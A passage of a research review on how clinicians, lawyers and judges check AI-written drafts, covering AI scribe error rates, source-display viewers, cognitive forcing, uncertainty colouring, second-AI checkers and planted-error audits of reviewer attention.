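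The studies suggest that people with more experience of a task are harder to mislead, but can still be misled. The best evidence comes from studies of images, where a specialist can look at the same scan as the software and form an independent opinion in seconds. The evidence for written answers is much weaker. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA improved accuracy at every level of experience, but that result does not show who resisted its wrong advice. In Seoul the least experienced physician missed the splint, but this was a single error by one person.

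The effect of showing the source also depends on what the error concerns. To check a fact about a particular patient, such as a recent weight, a specialist needs the record as much as a junior doctor does, so a display that makes the record easier to check could help both.

### The trial still missing

None of these studies tested whether a source display helps clinicians catch errors.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Known errors in the AI output |
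|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | Before and after seeing CORA's answer and sources | CORA's own, in 92 of 736 decisions |
| Kyoto discharge documents | AI draft or none | Not counted |
| Heart-failure summaries | AI summary or none | Not counted |
| Seoul discharge notes | AI draft or none | 1 invention and 6 omissions in 50 drafts |
| Replies to patients | Whether the draft contained an error | 4 planted in 18 drafts |
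| Mammograms | Whether the suggestion was right | 12 planted in 50 suggestions |

The missing trial would combine the two halves of this table. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see answers with no source, with a link, or with the source text on the same screen, and would plant errors of known types. They would then measure how many errors the clinicians caught, how many correct answers they rejected and how long they took. A randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that gives references and previews of the source text, seems similar. But *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) treats the problem as one of trust and adoption, and greater trust helps only when the answers are reliable.

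Chanda and colleagues propose varying the citations as well. Each answer, right or wrong, would come with evidence that supports it, evidence that only shares its topic, evidence that contradicts it, or no evidence, giving eight combinations. The researchers would decide which answer got which citation, so a physician's own opinion could no longer explain the difference. A medical trial should also include omissions among the planted errors.

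One practical obstacle is size. Suppose clinicians catch 33 per cent of errors without the display and 43 per cent with it, a gain as large as the one that Kim and colleagues found for links. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group must judge roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.10² ≈ 366

wrong answers. If half of all answers are wrong, that takes about 730 answers per group, or 19 clinicians judging 40 answers each. If 5 per cent are wrong, it takes about 7,300 answers and more than 180 clinicians per group. The true numbers would be higher still, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

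This helps explain why experimenters plant so many errors. A trial with half the answers wrong could still show which display works better while staying small enough for a hospital to run. To find out how many errors clinicians would miss in ordinary work, researchers would have to add a few at a time over months, as Evans and colleagues did when they inserted 50 cancers into a hospital's screening mammograms. They would also have to remove any errors the reviewer missed before they reached a patient.

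## How review goes in everyday practice

In everyday practice, nobody plants errors in the AI's answers to test reviewers, so we don't know how many errors they miss. Hospitals keep some relevant records, such as the changes clinicians make to an AI draft before they sign it, and researchers can ask people how they check. When a serious error gets through, a judge sometimes explains why.

### Visit notes drafted by an AI scribe

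In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe, which drafts the visit note from the conversation, for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' assessments of 356 of the drafts. The physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

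| Error | Meaning | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invention | The draft contains something that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misuses something that came up, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
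| Bias | The wording, or a gap, could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the sampled drafts had no reported problem. But 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent of the sample, had at least one error rated 4 or 5, such as an instruction, not in the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error before review.

Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64). *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites figures that show a similar pattern, with 44 per cent of invented sentences classed as major harm, compared with 16.7 per cent of omissions.

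The UC Davis figures count only the errors that physicians noticed. The physicians had been at the visit and typically assessed the draft about four hours later, so they could compare it with their memory. Nobody checked the drafts against the recordings. The physicians also had a form that named four kinds of error to look for, which a physician signing notes at the end of a clinic doesn't have. Some of the omissions may be matters of preference, because the form asked what the physician would have included.

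### Drafts that nobody changed

The scribe's vendor also measured how many words the physicians changed. Across the 960 notes with individual figures, the median change was 9.0 per cent of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) unchanged.

A physician may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they signed it without reading it, and the editing record looks the same either way. Most of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, so all 143 unedited drafts could have been fine. But if they contained serious errors as often as the assessed drafts did, about eight went into patients' records with a serious error. Comparing each note's error ratings with its edits would help settle this. Taylor and colleagues do not report such a comparison, though their health system is looking into one.

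Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4 per cent of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing data. Family doctors did report errors, but changed only 8.3 per cent. The specialists probably wanted their notes written differently. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Correcting one crucial word barely changes the percentage, as with the editing score in the PaperTrail study.

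Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals watch for a rise in the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. That is worth doing, but the share would also rise if the vendor released a better model. To tell the two apart, a hospital would need someone to check a sample of the signed notes.

### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts from two AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They sorted the changes into 713 edits, each covering a sentence or a few neighbouring ones.

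| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Technical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| How certain a statement was | 4.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one edit could concern several things. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug twice a day with 500 milligrams twice a day. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or corrected the side of the body. Changes in certainty were rare but could matter a lot. One clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, to a suspected drug rash after a negative test for the disease.

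So clinicians who edit change the content of notes as well as the wording. Many edits added detail to a statement that was already true (for example, "cramping" became "cramping at night"), so the 40 per cent figure for statements about tests is not an error rate. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, did not ask clinicians why they made each change, and did not check whether the draft or the final version was right. They studied only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians signed drafts unread.

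The epilepsy example also raises the question of which source a display should show. A single-screen display of the transcript, the obvious source for a visit note, would help a clinician check what was said but would be much less useful for checking whether it was true. If the patient said "one pump", the transcript would confirm the draft. The correct dose might be in the patient's chart, which most AI scribes cannot read, according to Guo and colleagues.

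Some evidence suggests that review removes most serious errors in dictated text. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are probably easier to spot than a fluent sentence about the wrong drug.

### A record viewer that opens the source

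Physicians can check a visit note partly from memory, but not a summary of a record they have never seen. For this situation, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a viewer that shows the AI summary on the left of the screen. When the user clicks on a sentence, the viewer opens the original note on the right, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. The summary reads like ordinary prose because it has no citation numbers or confidence scores.

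Forty-six physicians and medical students each spent about half an hour using the viewer on a video call between November 2023 and January 2024. They worked with two synthetic charts, one about an ankle injury and the other covering several years of outpatient care. Afterwards they completed the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score was 86.25, which is high.

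Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long participants took to check a statement or whether they noticed unsupported ones. The score is therefore evidence only that people found the screen pleasant and easy to use. One participant said the screen made it "much easier to trust the summary". At least one author is affiliated with Abstractive Health, a New York company, which is another reason to test the screen independently with planted errors.

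Participants liked being able to check only the statements that were important or surprising. This is a sensible way to use limited time, and it should catch a bizarre fabrication. It would not catch an out-of-date dry weight of 80 kilograms, because the number looks plausible. It also would not catch a fact missing from the summary, because there is nothing to click on.

The viewer finds the source sentence by similarity, so it can link a statement to a sentence that contradicts it. The software labelled a match "verified" if its similarity score was at least 0.70, though "similar" would be more accurate. That threshold came from clinicians' review of examples and was not formally validated. The viewer also shows only one source sentence per summary sentence, even when the summary sentence combines several. If a summary sentence gives a drug, its dose and the reason for it, the highlighted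 text may cover only the drug. The reviewer can read the whole note, but has to realise that the highlighted text may not be enough.

### Summaries of cancer records

In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries of real patient records at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. New patients often arrive with a PDF of scans, biopsies and letters from other hospitals, in varying formats. A physician assistant normally reads it and writes a history before the patient sees the surgeon. In September 2025, the team used a RAG system built on GPT-4o to draft the histories of 62 patients, citing the file and page for its information.

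Users rated most of the summaries highly for accuracy (84 per cent), usefulness (81 per cent) and citations (85 per cent). They also reported errors in 25 of the 62 summaries, and the researchers judged 13 of these critical, meaning they could have affected treatment. One summary put the cancer in the wrong breast. Another did not mention that a clip marking the biopsy site had moved.

Only ten summaries got a low rating for accuracy, so at least 15 of the 25 summaries with a reported error got a high one. Many of the errors were omissions, which a user may not count against accuracy. But a hospital that looked only at the accuracy ratings would have underestimated how much checking the summaries needed.

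The summaries did not clearly make the work less demanding. The team answered two NASA-TLX workload questions before and after the pilot, and the averages for mental demand and time pressure differed by about two points on a 20-point scale. Only 15 people answered before and eight after, so the difference could easily be chance, and the pilot could also have missed a real saving. The typical user was neutral on whether the tool saved time.

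Park and colleagues give several reasons. Users had to correct errors in 40 per cent of cases and fill gaps in 45 per cent. They also had to get used to a new way of working and rewrite the text in each surgeon's preferred style. One user pointed out that proofreading was an extra step that hadn't existed when they wrote the history themselves.

A viewer like the one Parambath and colleagues tested might have shortened part of this work by letting users open the cited page with one click. It would have done little for the rest. Of the 17 summaries with errors about imaging, 13 had left something out, and users had to read the imaging reports to find the omissions. A source display also doesn't reorder paragraphs to suit a surgeon.

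Four summaries also unexpectedly came without citations, mostly around the time of a system update. A reviewer who relied on citations to find the right page would have had to search the whole PDF.

As at UC Davis, Park and colleagues counted the errors that users noticed and reported during the pilot. They had checked an earlier version of the tool item by item against 50 charts. It gave complete information about mammograms 92 per cent of the time and about MRI scans 44.4 per cent of the time. They did not repeat this audit for the 62 pilot cases, so nobody knows how many errors the users missed.

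### What people report about their checking

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, and their most common tasks were referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, they estimated that they checked 70.3 per cent of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

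If these users caught 80 per cent of the errors in the outputs they checked and none in the rest, they would catch about 56 per cent of errors overall. The true rate could be lower, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. "Line by line" is also ambiguous. It could mean comparing each statement with the record, or just reading the draft for anything strange, which would reveal few omissions. However, some users may have skipped documents in which an error would do little harm. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish selective checking from complacency.

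Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). Users who had seen a clinically relevant error reported checking 74 per cent of outputs, compared with 64 per cent for those who had not. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

General worry about errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people check everything. Of the regular users, 73 per cent were concerned about factual mistakes, and their average trust in the AI's accuracy was 44 out of 100. They still left almost a third of the outputs without a full check. Only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance on using generative AI.

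Six of the 16 academic researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed said they hadn't checked because they would do it later, when they used the information in a paper or thesis. Waiting saves effort on material that never gets used, but researchers have to remember which statements are still unchecked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues suspect that some people never go back to check.

A successful check could also lead a reviewer to stop checking. One participant had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked one up in the original paper. She found it there, in two separate sentences, and accepted the next two quotations without checking them. A good source display might have the same effect if the first few clicks all confirm the answer.

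Participants also mistook relevance for support. Chatbots often opened their answers by restating the question and cited papers whose titles contained the right words. One participant said she had to open a paper to find out that it did not address her question. A neat list of academic references reassured one participant but made others suspicious because they had seen invented references before.

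These observations are more useful for explaining behaviour than for measuring it. The participants knew that a researcher was watching, though not that the study was about checking. They were also thinking aloud, but people don't usually mention a decision they make in half a second. Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they therefore could not see most quick decisions not to check. Polls by companies that sell AI or checking software deserve less weight than either study, because the sponsor has an interest in the answer and the respondents are often its customers or contacts.

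### More drafts than time

Tate and Yang (2026) argue in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that AI has made text cheap and fast to produce, and that organisations need to budget for the people who check it. They were responding to the New Zealand government's hope that AI would make up for a much smaller public service. Their article is an opinion piece with no measurements of reviewers, but rough arithmetic shows why the concern is reasonable.

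The busiest physician in the UC Davis pilot produced 809 notes with the AI scribe in two months. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, editing 809 notes would take about 61 hours, or a little over 80 minutes every working day. A manager would have to leave that much time in the schedule for the review to happen, though it is not a net loss, since writing the notes by hand would take time too.

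Few studies measure this editing work, according to O'Kane and colleagues. Hospitals more often record the total time clinicians spend in their notes, which usually falls after they adopt a scribe. In several of those studies the notes also got longer, so clinicians were spending less time on more text. Most of the time saved presumably comes from not having to type, but the same figures would appear if clinicians were also reading the drafts less carefully.

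### Errors that reached a court

Court rulings describe individual failures in more detail than any survey. They are a poor guide to how often review fails, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch before filing. They also overrepresent invented cases, which are easier to expose than real cases that a filing overstates.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm. They used it to write the brief without knowing that AI had produced the research. According to the special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle part of the case, nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

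The second firm saw an outline from a fellow lawyer, with citations in the usual form. Under the cost-benefit model, its lawyers had no reason to estimate the chance of error to be as high as they might have for a chatbot's answer. The special master nearly missed the problem as well. He found the cited cases persuasive, or at least interesting, but could not find two of them when he looked them up to read more. After he asked about those two, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that removed them but still contained other errors from the AI. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

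The English High Court dealt with a similar failure in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which it decided in the same judgment as *Ayinde*. The claimant wanted £89.4 million in damages. His solicitor had a professional duty to check the authorities, but relied on research his client had done, partly with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. The court called it extraordinary that the lawyer had relied on the client for legal research, instead of the other way round.

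In both cases, the person who should have checked the AI's work received it from another person. Showing the source would have helped only if the links and passages had been copied along with the text. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into an outline, an email or a witness statement, the next reader usually gets the citation without the source, and often no sign that AI wrote the text.

Judges' chambers have made similar mistakes. In the summer of 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They explained the errors in letters to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who published the letters that October. A law clerk had used Perplexity in one case, and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other. Both chambers had a procedure for checking drafts but issued these drafts before anyone had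 completed it.

Something similar happened with the false diabetes diagnosis in London, but the drug maker that received the FDA's warning letter had not independently reviewed its AI-written documents. Better evidence on the screen would not have stopped the two rulings, because the people responsible for checking them never got the chance. Judge Wingate wrote that a second law clerk now reviews every draft, and that his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version.

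## Tests of changes to the review procedure

Adding a second clerk, as Judge Wingate did, changes the review procedure but not what reviewers see on the screen. Researchers have tested some such changes in experiments, mainly asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer and marking the parts of an answer that may be wrong. Support for other changes, such as limiting how many items a person reviews in an hour, comes largely from practice in other fields or from argument.

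### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who read the AI's answer first may then look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing interrupts this, usually by making them commit to their own answer, or at least wait, before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. The AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions.

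Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer, which they could then revise. These three forcing steps had similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
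| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI did far better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. A 30-second wait per answer would also add more than eight hours to a review of 1,000 answers. On the whole task, including the choice of replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thought.

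Later tests with language models are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 employees of a large company answer questions about leave, travel and benefits. The screen showed an AI-drafted reply and the company document it was supposed to follow. Four of the eight drafts contained invented information. In some tasks, participants first had to write their own reply, read the document, or look at a highlighted passage. None of these steps significantly changed how often participants used invented text or how good their final replies were.

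There was little room for improvement, since participants used some part of the invented drafts only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the accurate ones. Having a short source on the same screen (the documents averaged 555 words) may account for much of this, but every participant had one, so the experiment can't test its effect. Some participants wrote a correct reply and then copied in the AI's text after it, even when the two conflicted. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this study as a sign that forcing can make automation bias worse, which is a stronger claim than the study's statistics support.

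A forcing step can also be a question about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. All four groups reported about the same workload.

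The paper's adjusted analysis makes this result less clear. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no questions. But the analysis also reverses the raw results on which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until this is resolved, the experiment provides weak support for using any of the questions.

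Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial comparing physicians who used AI from the start of a case with physicians who wrote down their own answers first. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who started with the AI scored 85 per cent on average and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for starting with the AI. This difference could also be due to chance, although it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

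The trial added no deliberate errors to the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so the physicians had little need for independent thinking to protect them from AI errors. The result might have been reversed if the AI had made more mistakes.

People can also give up a right answer after committing to it. The dermatologists who used CORA did so in 17 of 48 cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes were mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports those 38 mistakes as a bias rate of about 7 per cent, but the 560 assessments include ones in which the AI was right. The rate was therefore higher among the assessments in which the AI was wrong.

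*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a larger study in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Some groups may have more bias for forcing steps to correct than others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from crowdworkers with no stake in the task, and that studies of experts doing their usual work showed a weaker bias or none.

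### Marking the uncertain parts

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) coloured the measurements in an AI tool's answers according to the probabilities the model had calculated for them. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Measurements with a probability above 50 per cent appeared in green, and the rest in red. For "47.2" the software used the probability of "47", and for "0.248" that of "248". A green measurement could still be wrong, because the colour showed only how probable the model had calculated that token to be.

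In the second experiment, 120 crowdworkers each used the tool to decide which car in each of three pairs had more cargo space for its length. The tool was reliable for the first two pairs, but its first answer about the third pair was usually wrong.

| Third pair of cars | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Questions put to the tool | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

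The colours roughly doubled accuracy because they led people to ask the tool follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking it to compare both cars, 15 of 31 with colours followed up on the third pair, compared with 2 of 19 without. Following up took extra time, which was warranted. On the two easy pairs, red alone added no measurable time, while red and green together slowed people slightly, so a hospital that wanted to try this would probably do better with red alone.

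Even with the colours, people did little better than chance, and many saw a number in red but still used it.

The experiment also favoured the method more than ordinary work would. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair. Correct numbers were therefore mostly green and wrong ones mostly red, and anyone who asked again was likely to get a good answer. In ordinary work, a model that copies a dry weight of 80 kilograms from an out-of-date note will probably have high confidence in the number, and the software would colour it green.

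The researchers acknowledge that token probabilities are not always a good guide to accuracy, and that training on people's preferences can make them a worse one. They had to use an older model, GPT-3, because its successor did not provide the probabilities. In earlier research they cite, programmers benefited more when the software marked code that people would probably need to edit than when it marked code to which the model gave a low probability.

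Colour had the opposite effect in the highlighting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, perhaps because people took matching colours as reassurance and red as a warning. The two experiments used different tasks, but designers should consider what a colour will prompt people to do.

### Giving the case for and against

Reviewers may also be less likely to accept a wrong answer if the software does not recommend any answer. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the system presents the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. For the patient's dry weight, it might show both the March note and the newer one from June.

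There is less evidence for evaluative AI than for forcing or colours, although two-sided explanations helped somewhat in the fact-checking research that Irons and colleagues cite. Warren and colleagues did not test evaluative AI, but they showed one group a related kind of explanation. Software picked out the parts of the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and a model explained how these affected the AI's certainty. Participants who saw these explanations opened the full evidence about as rarely as those who saw ordinary ones, even though the explanations described conflicts.

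Reading the case against each answer also takes time. If it adds 15 seconds per answer, 1,000 answers take about four more hours, and there may be no good objection to 950 of them. A model told to find an objection may produce a weak one anyway, and the reviewer may then reject a correct answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Showing both sides would probably be more useful for a disputed diagnosis than for a date of birth.

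### A second AI as checker

Software can check every answer and show its rating to the human reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained a serious error, inserted deliberately. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in standard tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy score for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three AI models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

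This is good evidence that a warning from other models can help physicians. However, the same physicians got both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. Its main measure was also the quality of reasoning, not the share of errors caught. A more important limitation is that researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations. The checking models therefore had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes, but they might in ordinary use.

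Two models can share a mistake because they learned it from similar training text or because they read the same passages. The second model needs to do its own search, because if the retriever never finds the June note with the new dry weight, even a model from another company will approve the old weight just as readily.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer alone catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. A checker then flags 24 of the wrong answers, and the reviewer corrects all 24. The checker approves the other 26, including 20 on which it would have made the same mistake.

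| | Wrong answers without a flag | Share of those the reviewer catches | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Checker, reviewer equally careful | 26 | 80% | 5 |
| Checker, reviewer relaxes | 26 | 40% | 16 |

The checker halves the number of missed errors if the reviewer stays careful. On these numbers, if the reviewer relaxes and catches less than 62 per cent of the errors the checker approved, more errors get through than before. False alarms also take time. If the checker also flags 5 per cent of the right answers, the reviewer has 72 flags to investigate, which takes six hours at five minutes each.

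A checker can also be swayed by what it reads first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted in their own answers with the case, and in some transcripts the AI's supposedly independent analysis appeared to draw on them. It therefore seems sensible to give a checker the question and the source, but no one else's opinion until it has given its own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this idea by having AI programs that look for security flaws commit to a view first.

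### Planting errors to measure attention

None of these measures shows how many errors a hospital's own reviewers miss. To find out, the hospital can slip answers with known errors into the ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many the reviewers catch. In airport security, software similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors. The error detection rate is 30/40, or 75 per cent, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about

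1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.13

If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 88 per cent. Halving that margin of error would require 160 errors, four times as many. If a colleague catches 34 of the 40, the difference between their rates is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. A test with 40 errors can therefore identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it is too small to rank good reviewers.

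The result can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found 15 real errors over the same period, and real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 15 / 0.75 = 20 in total. The reviewer would then have missed about five, or between two and nine given the margin above.

The test depends on planting the right kinds of error. If 20 of the 40 planted errors were false statements and 20 were omissions, the reviewer could have caught every false statement but only half of the omissions. The overall rate of 75 per cent would hide the reviewer's serious weakness on omissions. Errors that look artificial are also a problem, because reviewers may learn to recognise them and catch a larger share of them than of real errors.

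If one in every 50 answers contains a planted error, it takes 2,000 answers to include 40 errors. At 30 seconds each, the planted answers add only 20 minutes of checking. Most of the work is in writing believable errors and making sure that none reaches a patient, so the software must restore the right answer whether or not the reviewer notices the error.

It is less certain that planted errors keep people attentive. The case for this comes from the experiments on rare targets, in which people missed a smaller share of targets when they were more common. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, planting an error in one of every 50 answers roughly triples the number of errors a reviewer could find. Telling reviewers about the errors they missed would also correct the impression that the tool is always right. But people who expect more errors may reject more right answers, so a hospital should also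 measure how often this happens.

### Risky items, time limits and second reviewers

Reviewers could check more thoroughly if they had fewer answers to check. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, and a full check takes five minutes per answer and catches 80 per cent of errors. Checking every answer takes 83 hours and misses 10 errors. If the software sends only the riskiest 200 answers to review, and these contain 35 of the errors, checking them takes 17 hours and 22 of the 50 errors are missed. If reviewers spent the same 17 hours checking all 1,000 answers, they would have one minute for each and would need to catch 56 per cent of errors to do as well.

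The whole benefit depends on how well the software recognises risk. If it chose 200 answers at random, they would contain only 10 errors. The software may also make mistakes on the same questions as the model that wrote the answers, so a rule based on subject matter, such as sending every change of dose to full review, might be safer. Someone also needs to check a random sample of the other 800 answers. If those contain 15 errors, a sample of 100 would include about two, so a failing rule would take a while to detect.

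Limits on items per hour are supported mainly by argument. A reviewer who must clear several hundred items in a day has less real power to disagree than one with enough time, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by lawyers. At 300 items in eight hours, each gets 96 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, the same 300 items need 25 hours, or more than three people. A limit shows how much staff time proper checking needs, but it can't make reviewers use that time to check. The only direct evidence on time here is from *Stuck on Suggestions*, where time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too uneven for a firm test.

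In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammogram. Using two reviewers works best when they make different mistakes. Of the 50 wrong answers in the earlier example, half contain a false statement and half leave something out. One reviewer who compares each answer with its passage catches 20 of the 25 false statements. A second who does the same catches four of the remaining five, but both miss all 25 omissions. At 30 seconds per answer, the second reading takes more than eight hours. That is over two hours for each extra error caught, while catching an error saves only one hour.

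The second reviewer could start from the source without seeing the AI's answer, which makes it possible to find information the AI left out. But clinicians took about seven minutes to read a general-practice record. At that rate, 1,000 records would take about 117 hours and the riskiest 200 about 23 hours, so few organisations could spare the time to check everything this way.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject an answer without being punished for slowing things down. The Mondaq article argues that incentives decide whether people use their formal authority, though it offers no test of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the nearest experimental support, which concerns effort. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A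 form that lets reviewers accept an answer with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it could therefore let errors through, even if the reviewer has noticed them and has the authority to object.
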